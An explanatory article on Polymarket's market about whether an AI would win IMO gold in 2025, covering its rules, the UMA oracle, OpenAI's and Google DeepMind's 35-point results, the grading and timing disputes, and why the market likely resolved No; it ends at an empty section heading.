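# Polymarket's "AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?" market and its resolution

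## What did the market ask, and how was it to be settled?

"AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?" was a market on Polymarket, a website where people trade contracts on real-world events. The IMO is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. In July 2025, the AI laboratories OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of their models had reached a gold-medal score on that year's problems. The last trades in the market still priced "No" at 99.9 cents out of a possible 100, because the market's rules left the outcome to two bodies other than the laboratories and the IMO.

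### The contest

The IMO began in 1959. Each country sends six pre-university students, who work on six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025) in Google DeepMind's announcement of its result, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The students sit two sessions of four and a half hours and write full proofs without internet access. OpenAI ran its model under the same conditions, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2025) in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*.

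Each problem is worth seven points, and a perfect score is 42. About half of the contestants receive a medal and roughly 8% receive gold. The cut-off for gold changes from year to year because it depends only on how the human contestants scored. The research group Epoch AI calls medals "a fickle metric" in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* because gold is easier for an AI to win when the problems are hard for students but easy for machines. In 2025 the cut-off was 35, the value of five complete solutions. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that both laboratories' models solved the same five problems, just enough for gold.

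"Gold medal" can therefore mean either the award a student receives for ranking high enough among other students or the score needed for that award, which an AI can reach without entering the contest.

### What a share pays

Polymarket's users trade against one another, buying and selling Yes and No shares in each market at prices between $0 and $1. When a market resolves, each winning share pays $1 and each losing share pays nothing.

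Suppose one trader buys 100 Yes shares in the IMO market at 40 cents each, for $40, and another buys 100 No shares at 60 cents each, for $60. If the market resolves to "Yes", the first trader collects $100, a $60 profit, and the No shares are worthless. If it resolves to "No", the second trader collects $100 and the first loses the $40. Either trader can sell before the market resolves. If the Yes price rises to 70 cents, for example, the first trader can sell for $70 and keep a $30 profit regardless of the outcome.

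Paying 40 cents for a Yes share makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance of collecting the dollar is above 40%, which is why people read the price as a probability. But it is the probability that the market resolves to "Yes", and that takes two things. An AI has to reach a gold-medal score, and the rules have to count it. Roughly:

price of Yes ≈ P(an AI reaches a gold-medal score) × P(the rules count it, given that it happened)

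A trader who saw an 80% chance of a gold-medal score and a 50% chance that the rules would count it would have valued a Yes share at 40 cents. A trader who was certain of the score but saw only a 40% chance that the rules would count it would have valued the share the same, so nobody could tell the two views apart from the price alone. Once traders all know that an AI has achieved the score, the first chance is close to 100%, and any doubt still reflected in the price is about the rules.

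Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, anticipated this problem in a 2021 exchange about the same feat. The market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, on the forecasting site Manifold, quotes his complaint that a condition in one of the existing challenges could keep such a claim from being "judged true even where the technical capability exists". He forecast only the capability, an option that buyers of Polymarket's Yes shares did not have.

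Prediction markets on other subjects also run into this problem. The law firm Steptoe describes a case from the 2026 Super Bowl, in which traders put about $57 million into contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at halftime. She danced on stage briefly, without a microphone. Polymarket resolved its contract to "Yes", so each Yes share was worth $1. Its competitor Kalshi, whose rulebook excluded dancing without singing, froze trading and settled at the last traded price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No.

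The IMO market was a decent size for Polymarket. Struct, a site that tracks trading on Polymarket, puts its volume at $1 million, over 7,740 transactions by 929 traders, or a little over $1,000 per trader. Volume counts a share again each time it changes hands, so the sum at stake at any one moment was smaller. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counts 435,672 markets that settled on Polymarket between January 2021 and mid-March 2026, with $54.4 billion wagered. The mean is about $125,000 per market, an eighth of the IMO market's volume, although big political markets pull that mean up.

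Struct gives the market's closing date, 31 December 2025, but no opening date. In the last trades it lists, several people spent a few cents each on Yes shares at a tenth of a cent, and one trader made three purchases of 100 No shares for $99.90, each of which would earn ten cents if "No" won.

### The wording of the rules

The rules are four sentences long. The market's listing on another site, Accrue's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?*, has the same text as Struct's.

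According to the opening sentence, the market resolves to "Yes" if "any AI gets a gold medal" at the Olympiad by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 December 2025. "Any AI" sets no limit on who built the system, how much computing power it used, or whether the public can download it. "Gets a gold medal" is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it would make the question pointless, because the IMO gives medals to students on national teams and no AI could have received one. Most people who saw the title probably took it to mean a gold-medal score. The rules don't define the phrase or specify who should mark an AI's proofs or how long the AI may take to write them.

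Under the second sentence, every other case resolves to "No". The rules provide no refund or extension for an unclear case, so the market also resolves to "No" if nobody can establish a "Yes" by the deadline.

The rules name two resolution sources to decide the outcome. The IMO Grand Challenge is a challenge from researchers to build an AI that wins IMO gold under stated conditions. The AIMO Prize (Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad Prize) is a fund from the trading firm XTX Markets, with $5 million for what the Oxford Mathematical Institute describes as the first "publicly-shared" model capable of IMO gold. The rules do not list the IMO's own organisers, the AI laboratories or the press as sources.

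Under the last sentence of the rules, the market would resolve to "Yes" if "either source" showed before the deadline that an AI "has won the challenge/prize". The sentence before it joins the two sources with "and", but "either" makes clear that a win under one of them was enough. The rules begin with a gold medal in the Olympiad but end with winning a challenge or a prize, and an AI could score 35 points without qualifying for the prize money. "The prize" is also slightly ambiguous, because the AIMO fund pays progress prizes for smaller milestones too, though the grand prize is the natural reading.

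An AI could also reach the score without either source publishing anything about it. The better reading seems to be that the default would then apply, because Polymarket's documentation defines a resolution source as "where the outcome will be determined from", and neither source would have provided a basis for "Yes". A holder of Yes shares could argue that the last sentence merely adds a route to "Yes", and that a well-attested gold-medal score would be enough under the opening sentence alone. The stricter reading takes some work to arrive at, and the title gives no hint of it. Polymarket does warn users that the title describes the question but "the rules define how it resolves". The same documentation lists the handling of ambiguous cases among the things that a market's rules specify, but the IMO market's rules had no such passage.

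Polymarket opened *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* on 12 November 2025, almost four months after the laboratories' announcements. Its rules have the same two sources and the same last sentence as the 2025 market's. The only real change is a start date of 1 January 2026, which excludes anything an AI did in 2025.

### The UMA oracle

For most of its markets, Polymarket relies on UMA to apply the rules. UMA is a protocol that records facts about the world on a blockchain, where the contracts that hold the traders' money can use them. UMA calls its system an "optimistic oracle". An oracle is a service that supplies outside facts to a blockchain, and this one is optimistic because it accepts a proposed answer as correct unless someone objects within a set time.

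Polymarket's software files a request for an answer when it creates a market, as UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) explains, and the request then waits until someone proposes an outcome. The proposer puts up a bond, usually $750, and gets it back with a reward if the answer stands. Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?*, which Polymarket's users maintain, gives the usual reward as $5. These amounts discourage speculative proposals, because risking $750 to earn $5 pays only for someone who is more than 99.3% sure (750 divided by 755), assuming that a wrong answer always draws an objection.

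They did not discourage them enough. UMA found that in the three months before August 2025, experienced proposers were right 99.7% of the time and everyone else 85.8%. On 29 July 2025, *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a new contract, managed by Polymarket, that lets Polymarket decide for each market whether to restrict proposals to a list of approved addresses. UMA began enforcing the list on 5 September. According to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025), the list held 177 addresses by November, each with at least five proposals in the previous six months and at least 95% accuracy. The IMO market was already trading in July, so its request probably stayed with the older contract, under which anyone could propose.

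A proposal opens a two-hour challenge period, during which anyone may dispute the answer by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the answer is final and the market pays out. Nearly all markets end this way; UMA put its dispute rate at about 1.3% in August 2025.

Polymarket says that after a dispute, the two sides have 24 to 48 hours to argue and post evidence on UMA's Discord server, and then holders of UMA's token vote. (Elsewhere in its documentation, Polymarket says that the first dispute only leads to a new proposal, and that a vote requires a second dispute.) The vote lasts 48 hours. During the first 24, holders who have staked their tokens, meaning locked them up in order to vote, submit encrypted votes so that they cannot see one another's choices. They reveal their votes during the next 24.

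Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?* lists four options for voters: No, Yes, an even split, and Too Early. An even split, which voters rarely choose, pays 50 cents on every share. To win, an option needs at least 65% support in a vote with at least 5 million tokens taking part. UMA adopted the 65% threshold in May 2025, replacing a simple majority. UMA's *DVM 2.0*, the technical description of the voting system, defines support as a share of all staked tokens. If a vote misses either threshold, it rolls over into another round. The winner of the dispute recovers its own bond and receives half of the loser's, a total of $1,125 on the usual terms.

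Voters could have answered "Too Early" to a proposal of "No" in August 2025, since an AI still had until the end of December to win. "Yes" could be proposed at any time, but the proposer would have had to argue that a gold-medal score was enough without any statement from the two named sources. Voters who disagreed could also have answered "Too Early" and left the market open. The rules thus allowed trading to continue for months after the news that seemed to answer the question.

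Polymarket's one way to intervene before a vote is to publish a clarification of the market's rules, which must not change the basic intent of the question. Since May 2025, UMA has shown these clarifications to voters in its voting application. A clarification stating whether the laboratories' own announcements counted would have removed most of the doubt about the IMO market.

UMA also advises its voters to read the market's description and any sources listed there, and warns that some people in the discussion argue for whichever side they have money on. It suggests using the market price as a "sanity check". It tells voters not to follow the price, but to do extra research before they vote against strong odds. The advice about extra research would have applied to a token holder who favoured "Yes" in a market where Yes shares cost a tenth of a cent.

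## What did OpenAI and Google DeepMind announce, and how did the price move?

OpenAI announced a score of 35 out of 42 on Saturday, 19 July 2025, and Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Public listings of the market do not show how the price of a Yes share moved on those days. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists only the last 25 trades, from around the turn of the year, when Yes shares traded at 0.1 to 0.3 cents. Neither Struct nor Accrue gives a price for July 2024, early 2025, the eve of the contest or the autumn. Some accounts from July 2025 mention prediction markets but do not name Polymarket.

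### From silver to the eve of the contest

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of that year's six IMO problems and scored 28 points, one short of the gold cut-off of 29. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former gold medallists, marked the solutions by the criteria for human contestants, Scientific American reported. But the systems worked under much easier conditions than the students. Experts first translated the problems by hand into a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and the systems then took up to three days on some of them. The one-point gap also made the systems look closer to gold than they were, because the cut-off changes from year to year. A score of 28 would have been seven points short in 2025.

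The first AlphaGeometry could solve 54% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and by February 2025 its successor could solve 84%, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*. That spring, Google reported that Deep Think, an unreleased version of its Gemini language model, scored 49% on the USA's national olympiad.

Just before the contest, Epoch AI gave reasons to doubt that language models were ready. Developers improve these models' mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and relies heavily on problems with a short final answer, but IMO graders want a rigorous proof. Epoch AI also thought that all AI systems lacked creativity, and noted that AlphaProof had used brute force on the one very hard problem it solved in 2024.

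MathArena, a project that tests publicly available models on new contest problems, then ran several of them on the 2025 paper. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 31.5%, or roughly 13 points, while gold required 35. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 11.9%, or five points. The mathematician Emily Riehl writes in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that none of the five models in the test produced a completely correct solution, but Epoch AI credits Gemini 2.5 Pro with one solved problem, taking the best of four attempts.

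The odds on Manifold appear to have dropped that week from about 50% to about 26%. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, mentions "some prediction markets" that gave any AI about an 18% chance of gold by 2025, but he does not name them, so Polymarket's price may or may not have been 18 cents. The pessimism was reasonable given the public models, but it did not account for what the laboratories had not released. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that one day before OpenAI's post, people were treating the public models' poor results as proof of AI's limits.

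### OpenAI, 19 July

Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced on X at about 1 a.m. Pacific time that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5 completely. The model worked from the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, without internet access or software tools. According to the announcement, as quoted by Willison, OpenAI had three former IMO medallists mark each proof independently and settle the scores by unanimous agreement. Wei published the proofs the same day.

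The model offered no solution to problem 6. Wei said it "knew" it did not have a correct one, which he considered an encouraging sign. Of about 630 contestants, six received all seven points on that problem and 55 others received some points, according to Willison's second post on the results.

Scientific American (2025) reports that a three-person team at OpenAI had started the project only a few months before the contest. Noam Brown, a member of the team, said they had not built the model specifically for the IMO. He credited new general techniques for tasks whose results are hard to check, and said the model thinks for hours, whereas o1, an earlier OpenAI model, thought for seconds. In 2021, when Wei's doctoral adviser asked him to forecast AI's mathematical ability in July 2025, Wei predicted a score of only 30% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems far easier than the IMO's.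 OpenAI said it would not release a model this strong for several months.

The weak point in OpenAI's claim was that the company had arranged the marking of its own model. Joseph Myers, who had helped to mark Google's 2024 solutions, had warned against this three weeks before the announcement, in a discussion archived by the Lean community (2025). He wrote that a proper test needed marking by that year's IMO coordinators, the mathematicians who settle contestants' marks on the same problems. He added that if a model made many attempts, the model, not people, should choose which ones to submit. After the announcement, Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's own attempt, objected that OpenAI had not used the IMO's official marking guidelines, TechRepublic reports. Luong worked for a competitor, but his objection was reasonable, because OpenAI's model had scored 35 points, with none on problem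 6, and losing one point on any other problem would have turned gold into silver.

This matters less if the proofs are complete, because a marking scheme sets how many points to deduct for gaps. In the discussion under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one reader went through both companies' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5. He found OpenAI's answer to problem 4 long-winded and circular, but thought that all the answers he read contained valid proofs and would most likely have earned full marks. This is only one reader's check of three problems, but the proofs were published, so anyone who doubted the score could have pointed to an error.

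### Google DeepMind, 21 July

Google DeepMind's model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, solved the same five problems for the same 35 points. It also worked in natural language and, unlike the 2024 systems, finished within the students' time limit. Luong and Lockhart describe the method in more detail than OpenAI did. The model explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them before answering. Google had trained it further on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving, given it a collection of high-quality solutions to other mathematics problems, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions.

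The main difference was that the IMO confirmed Google's score but not OpenAI's. Google submitted its solutions to IMO coordinators, who marked them by the same criteria as the students' work. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, then confirmed that Google DeepMind had earned 35 points, "a gold medal score", and said that graders had found the solutions clear and precise.

Dolinar confirmed only the answers. In a statement that Riehl quotes in Scientific American, he said the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power the companies used, whether any human took part, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. Google's announcement carries a similar note. The IMO said the companies had "privately tested closed-source AI models on this year's problems", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025).

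Some graders of the students' papers thought that even "officially graded" went too far. A volunteer grader writes in *IMO 2025* (2025) that such claims are "misrepresentations at best", because asking a few individual graders to check a solution is very different from sending it through the IMO's full process. According to the grader, employees of an unnamed AI company carried laptops around the dinner after the closing ceremony and asked graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* gives the same account and adds that such a check leaves out confidential marking schemes, input from the national team leaders, and discussion among coordinators to keep the marks consistent. Neither account identifies the company as Google, and Dolinar's public statement suggests that Google's grading involved more than a few checks over dinner. Still, the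 IMO had no formal rules for AI participation, so nobody had defined "official" in advance.

News reports mostly skipped these distinctions. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) said that Google had "officially entered the competition", although no AI competed against the students for a medal. TechCentral, in South Africa, ran a news agency's report as *AI wins gold at international maths olympiad* (2025), a headline very close to the title of Polymarket's market. A trader who followed the news but did not read the rules would have had good reason to think the question was settled.

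### The quarrel over timing

The IMO had asked the AI companies working with it to delay announcing their results so that the students would get attention first. Edwards reports that Harmonic, a start-up in that group, posted on 20 July that the IMO's board had asked the group to wait until 28 July. Mikhail Samin, who publicly criticised OpenAI's timing, said the companies had agreed on that date with IMO representatives at meetings on 16 July.

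Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, criticised OpenAI without naming it. He wrote that his company had not announced on the Friday because it respected the board's "original request" that all laboratories wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved. He added that it had since received permission to publish. Edwards reports that OpenAI's post prompted Google to bring its announcement forward from 28 July.

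Brown replied that OpenAI had consulted an IMO board member before posting and had waited until after the award ceremony, as the member asked. "At no point did anyone request that we announce later than that," he wrote, in a post that Willison reproduces. He also explained why OpenAI was outside the group. About two months earlier, the IMO had invited it to take part in a version of the contest that used Lean, a formal language for computer-checked proofs. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, and Brown said nobody had offered it a natural-language option.

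The accounts conflict on whether OpenAI waited even that long. An IMO coordinator told Samin that the post came before the closing ceremony and called OpenAI's conduct "rude and inappropriate". Brown said OpenAI posted after the ceremony had ended, at 6 p.m. on Australia's east coast, where the contest took place. According to the grader's account in *IMO 2025*, an AI company posted within an hour of the students receiving their medals. That fits Brown's version better, although the ceremony could have continued after the medals.

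On the later date, Brown and his critics may both be right. OpenAI had not joined the meetings on 16 July, so it could have been unaware of the agreement and was not a party to it. But Mowshowitz quotes someone involved in the meetings who expected that OpenAI could have joined if it had contacted the IMO and offered to cooperate. He seems right to conclude that OpenAI broke no promise but failed to honour the competition properly and passed up a chance of outside verification. The lack of verification mattered more to the market than the discourtesy, because traders had only OpenAI's word to rely on for a whole weekend.

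### Tao's objection

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and an IMO gold medallist, raised a different concern. He asked readers to imagine a student team's leader changing the exam's format. The leader might give the students days for each problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or let them use textbooks and algebra software. All six students might work on a problem together, with the leader steering them away from dead ends. Or each might write a solution and the leader submit only the best. If none was good enough, the team could withdraw without anyone knowing it had taken part.

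The students still write the solutions in every version, but a team that might miss bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of the altered ones. Tao therefore warned against simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, unless someone other than the competing teams had set the test conditions. He said he would not comment on any self-reported result whose methodology had not been disclosed before the contest, and that he did not have a particular result in mind.

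A model's score can depend heavily on the set-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model, had earned about 13 points in MathArena's test. On 21 July, Huang and Yang (2025) reported in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* that it could solve five of the six problems when they ran it through a procedure with many additional steps. According to readers who discussed the work, the prompts also suggested trying induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. Riehl raises a related concern about the laboratories' models, which is that such systems often generate many solutions and submit the one they judge strongest, as if several students had worked separately and then handed in their best paper.

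Mowshowitz accepts Tao's objections but thinks they matter mainly for comparing one model with another. He argues that nearly any high-school student given the extra time, the teammates and the choice of best attempt would still almost always score zero. This is a persuasive argument for the models' ability, since choosing the best attempt doesn't help a system that never produces a correct proof, but it does less to address possible human help, which the IMO said it could not rule out.

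Tao's objection also matters less for a market on "any AI" than it would for a ranking of models, because undisclosed failures would not undo one success and the rules set no limit on computing power. Epoch AI was unimpressed because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. It attributes this to bad luck. The mix of problems gave AI little chance to show anything new, so the results revealed little about progress. That would not have affected a Yes share either, because the score still reached the gold-medal level.

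### The months to December

Harmonic later released formal proofs for five of the six problems, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reached a silver-medal level with four. Both used Lean, so a computer could check the proofs without a panel of graders. But as Riehl notes in Scientific American, people had to put the questions into a form the models could handle, and the models needed days.

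The next Olympiad was not until July 2026, so any price change from August 2025 onwards would mostly have reflected traders' views of the market's rules.

The missing July prices would help show how traders read the rules. If traders had expected a gold-medal score to be enough, Yes should have jumped towards a dollar on 19 July, or on 21 July if they wanted the IMO's confirmation first. If they had read the rules strictly from the start, the price should have hardly moved on either day. A rise followed by a slide through the autumn would mean that many people bought Yes on the news and found out about the two named sources later. Yes shares eventually traded at a tenth of a cent, which is compatible with all three paths.

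## Did the July results meet the rules, and how was the market resolved?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both kept their models closed, which was enough to disqualify their results under both resolution sources. The market almost certainly resolved to "No", although its public listings do not show the formal decision.

### The IMO Grand Challenge

Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, announced the challenge in September 2019 in the thread *IMO Grand Challenge* on the Lean community's chat server (de Moura, 2019). When someone asked about a reward, he joked about glory and "7 digit salaries".

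The IMO Grand Challenge website describes a contest very different from the one students enter. The AI receives each problem in Lean and must return a Lean proof that the checking program can verify within ten minutes, roughly the time a human judge spends on a student's solution. The AI gets the same four and a half hours as the students for each set of three problems, with unlimited computing power but no internet. Its developers must release it as open source before the first day of the Olympiad, and other people must be able to reproduce it easily. The AI wins if its score would have earned a human contestant a gold medal.

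There is no partial credit, so the score is always a multiple of seven. An AI would have needed five complete solutions for gold in both 2025, when the cut-off was 35, and 2024, when it was 29.

The organisers never finished these rules. On their site, they called the rules "only a preliminary proposal" and said that work on translating IMO problems into Lean was under way. That passage was still there in July 2025, nearly six years after the launch. One obstacle was that many problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. If a problem asks how many roots an equation has, an AI could reply "the number of roots of this equation" and prove it correct. Lean would accept the proof, but a human marker would not. In the thread *Current status?* (Lacker, 2020), contributors discussed this difficulty at length, and in August 2023 one complained that the committee still had not made a decision.

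The committee was a loose group from the start. Daniel Selsam, who created the challenge, explained in the thread *Team* (Massot, 2019) that its members were simply people who thought the challenge worthwhile and would help develop the rules. Kevin Buzzard, a committee member and mathematician at Imperial College London, confirmed in August 2023 that the committee had "not done anything in years". There is no sign that anyone updated the site in 2025.

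The demand for formal proofs made more sense in 2019 than it did by 2025. Quanta Magazine (2020) quotes Buzzard doubting that computers could find the opening idea of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. If a machine did produce a long proof, people would want a reliable way to check it. But in January 2023 Selsam wrote that he now considered the formal approach "the underdog". He argued that it needed a lot of human work that few people had a reason to do, whereas systems working in ordinary language would improve as language models grew. The July results bore him out, as they came from ordinary-language systems, which his own challenge excluded.

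People who followed the challenge noticed this at once. Kunvar Thaman opened a thread on the day of Google's announcement, *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, 2025), by saying that he did not think the result qualified, because the model was proprietary. Another participant called the challenge "sort of dead", and a third doubted that anyone was claiming to have met its conditions. One newcomer suggested that the committee could relax the demands for open source and Lean, since the IMO had already verified Google's solutions. Thaman objected to dropping agreed criteria after the event. Buzzard then wrote that the intent had been "absolutely to demand the use of interactive theorem provers and open source methods". (Interactive theorem provers are programs such as Lean.)

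That is the closest either resolution source came to a ruling on the July results. It was one member's comment in a chat rather than a committee decision, but it made any claim that either company had won hard to defend.

### The AIMO Prize

XTX Markets launched the $10 million AIMO Prize in November 2023. Half of the money is for the grand prize, which goes to the first "publicly-shared" model to enter an AIMO-approved competition and perform at a standard equivalent to IMO gold, according to XTX Markets' *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*. The other half is for progress prizes.

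Models competing for this prize receive the problems in ordinary language and can answer the same way, without Lean. David Renshaw noted this big difference from the Grand Challenge that month in *AI Math Olympiad Prize* (Renshaw, 2023). The terms are also more lenient about when developers have to share their work. XTX Markets requires participants to have followed its public-sharing protocol "by the time the prize is awarded", so a team could apparently reach the score before publishing.

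Sharing a model in this sense means much more than letting people use it. For the first progress prize, XTX Markets required teams to publish their code, methodology, data and model parameters. Google planned to give a version of its model to selected testers and then to paying subscribers, and OpenAI planned no release for months, so neither plan came close to that level of sharing. A $5 million prize was also a weak incentive for a leading laboratory to give away its best model.

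The rules also required the model to enter an approved competition, so publishing everything in August would not have been enough. Neither company is known to have entered one, and the IMO described their work as private testing.

AIMO's organisers do not appear to have commented publicly on the July results. In August 2025, XTX Markets still described the grand prize on its site as the end point of a series of increasingly difficult progress prizes. Simon Frieder, who manages the prize, spoke at a machine-learning conference that July. His abstract, *AIMO Remarks* (Frieder, 2025), argues that open models are rapidly catching up with proprietary ones on tasks where researchers agree on the right benchmarks, but it does not mention the Olympiad results. At the end of October, users of the forecasting site Manifold were still betting on the grand prize as unclaimed. *When will an AI win the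 $5 million XTX AI Mathematical Olympiad* put the chance of a win in 2025 at 30%, while a related market put the chance of one before 2026 at 10%. The gap suggests that neither number deserves much weight.

### The two systems against the conditions

| Condition | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| **IMO Grand Challenge** | | |
| Score high enough for gold | Yes, according to its own graders | Yes, according to IMO coordinators |
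| Problems and proofs in Lean | No | No |
| Students' time limit | Yes | Yes |
| No internet | Yes | Yes |
| Open source before the contest | No | No |
| **AIMO Prize** | | |
| Standard equivalent to gold | Yes, according to its own graders | Yes, according to IMO coordinators |
| Entry in an approved competition | None known | None known |
| Publicly shared model | No | No |

The entries for time and internet access rest on the companies' own accounts, since the IMO did not validate their methods.

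OpenAI had turned down the IMO's invitation to the Lean version of the contest. Harmonic's system used Lean and solved enough problems for gold, but it needed days, far longer than the Grand Challenge allows. The market's rules covered "any AI", so a win by Harmonic would have counted as much as one by Google.

### Did official grading make a difference?

In public, the main difference between the two claims was official grading, but a certificate from the IMO does not satisfy the conditions of either resolution source. The Grand Challenge uses a computer check instead of human markers to avoid arguments about scoring, and the AIMO Prize depends on performance in a competition that AIMO has approved.

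It could have served as a substitute if the Grand Challenge had accepted proofs in ordinary language. In January 2023 Joseph Myers, who was not on the committee but took a close interest in its rules, wrote that a fair test would need new problems, a public declaration of entry beforehand, formal problem statements agreed in advance, and marks that outsiders could verify. For proofs in ordinary language, he thought the minimum was an independent assessment by someone who had coordinated the marking of the same problem at that year's IMO. Google's result met that standard, but OpenAI's did not. The committee never adopted Myers's suggestion.

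The grading would have mattered if the market's opening sentence were enough on its own. Only one AI had to qualify, so a trader arguing for "Yes" could then have relied on the IMO president's statement about Google and ignored OpenAI.

### The case for "Yes"

The market resolves to "Yes" if any AI "gets a gold medal". No buyer can have expected the IMO to award an actual medal to an AI, so the phrase has to mean a gold-medal score. More than five months before the deadline, the IMO's president confirmed that Google DeepMind had achieved that score.

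Both resolution sources use "gold" to mean performance at the gold-medal level. The Grand Challenge is based on the medal an AI would have earned "if it were a human competitor", and the AIMO Prize on a standard "equivalent to" gold. Disqualifying Google's model because it was not a contestant would therefore also disqualify a future winner of the Grand Challenge, yet the rules expressly count such a win as "Yes".

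The sentence about the two sources is compatible with this reading because under it the market resolves to "Yes" if one of them shows that an AI has won, not *only* if one of them does. The word "Otherwise" comes directly after the sentence about the gold medal, so the cases it resolves to "No" are those in which no AI gets gold. If the market's creator had wanted to require a win under one of the two named challenges, they could easily have written "only if", and a title that mentions neither challenge would have been an odd choice.

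The argument is stronger because the Grand Challenge's committee was inactive and its rules were unfinished, which left hardly anyone to declare a winner. Since the Olympiad's own president had spoken, traders could reasonably say that a market should not depend on an announcement from a body that had stopped working.

OpenAI's wording may also have misled people. Alexander Wei called the result a "longstanding grand challenge in AI", and The Sun Malaysia's *Humans outperform AI at top maths contest despite gold level scores* (2025) repeated the phrase. Wei meant the feat in general, but a trader who saw "IMO Grand Challenge" in the rules could easily have connected the two.

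### The case for "No"

Read literally, the condition in the opening sentence was never met. The IMO's regulations give its first aim as discovering and encouraging mathematically gifted young people. In 2025, 641 students from 112 countries took part, and all the gold medals went to students. A note on the page for Polymarket's 2026 market, which has the same wording, makes this distinction between official entry and a separate evaluation after the contest. On its own, the literal reading is not a very good argument, because it makes the title pointless and conflicts with how both sources use the word "gold".

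A much better argument is that, even if "gold medal" means a gold-medal score, under the rules it is up to the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize to determine whether an AI achieved one. Neither body declared a winner, and neither company met the conditions for winning. If any credible report of the score were enough, there would have been no reason to name these two bodies or to leave out the IMO.

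The last sentence of the rules supports this. An AI that wins the Grand Challenge or the AIMO grand prize has, by definition, performed at the level of IMO gold, so the last sentence would be redundant if a gold-medal score were enough by itself. It isn't redundant if the opening sentence requires an actual medal, because a win under one of the sources is then another way to reach "Yes", or if the outcome ultimately depends on the two sources. The July results lead to "No" under either interpretation.

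The market's creator cannot have intended "the prize" in the last sentence to include AIMO's progress prizes, though a holder of Yes shares could argue that it does. XTX Markets had planned to share $253,952 among up to five teams in July 2024, based on their scores in an online competition. If such awards counted, the market could have been due to resolve to "Yes" before the 2025 Olympiad began.

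So "No" fits the rules better, even though the title alone would favor "Yes". Traders still did not treat the matter as closed in May 2026, when Yes shares in Polymarket's 2026 market were priced above 60 cents.

### The closing trades and the formal record

By the end of 2025, the price reflected almost no disagreement. Of the last 25 trades at Struct, 20 were in Yes shares and totaled about 65 cents, while the five in No shares totaled about $315. One trader sold 264 Yes shares for 26 cents that would have paid $264 if the market had resolved to "Yes". Buyers at a tenth of a cent stood to make roughly a thousand times their money, so their purchases look more like long-shot bets than considered judgments about the rules.

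The question was also still open after July in another Polymarket contract. *Nothing ever happens AI edition* was a bet that none of five AI milestones, including "AI wins IMO gold medal", would occur between 19 September and 31 December 2025. There was no Olympiad in that period, so the item makes most sense if its author thought that July had not settled the matter and that a declaration might still come. The author may also have just copied the titles of markets that were still open. The last trades priced the chance of *any* of the five at about a tenth of a cent, which implies almost no chance of a late declaration of IMO gold.

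The formal decision is harder to document because neither Struct nor Accrue gives an outcome. Struct gives the rules and the trades, and Accrue gives the rules and the total volume. Neither site shows who proposed an answer to the UMA oracle or when, and neither includes comments from traders. No dispute or vote is documented. Both sites reproduce the original four-sentence rules without any clarification, which suggests but does not prove that Polymarket never issued one.

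"No" is still very likely the official outcome. It was the default under the rules, and neither source had declared a winner by the deadline. People were also paying 99.9 cents for No shares at the turn of the year, to make at most a tenth of a cent per share, which suggests they saw little risk of "Yes".

The market was still trading in December, which also shows that no "Yes" proposal had succeeded in July. If someone had proposed "Yes" after the announcements and nobody had objected within two hours, the market would have paid out and trading would have ended. Either nobody proposed "Yes", or someone did and the proposal failed. Large holders of Yes shares had a motive to propose it, since each share would have paid a dollar if the proposal succeeded, but there is no evidence that anyone did.

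## How did other markets and bets treat the same results?

On the forecasting site Manifold, two contracts on an AI winning IMO gold in 2025 resolved to "Yes". Another resolved to "No" because it required a model that the public could already use. Kalshi, a real-money market like Polymarket, named the same two bodies, and its terms also led to "No". The contracts differed in their conditions and in who applied them, but very little on whether the models had earned 35 points.

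### The Yudkowsky–Christiano bet

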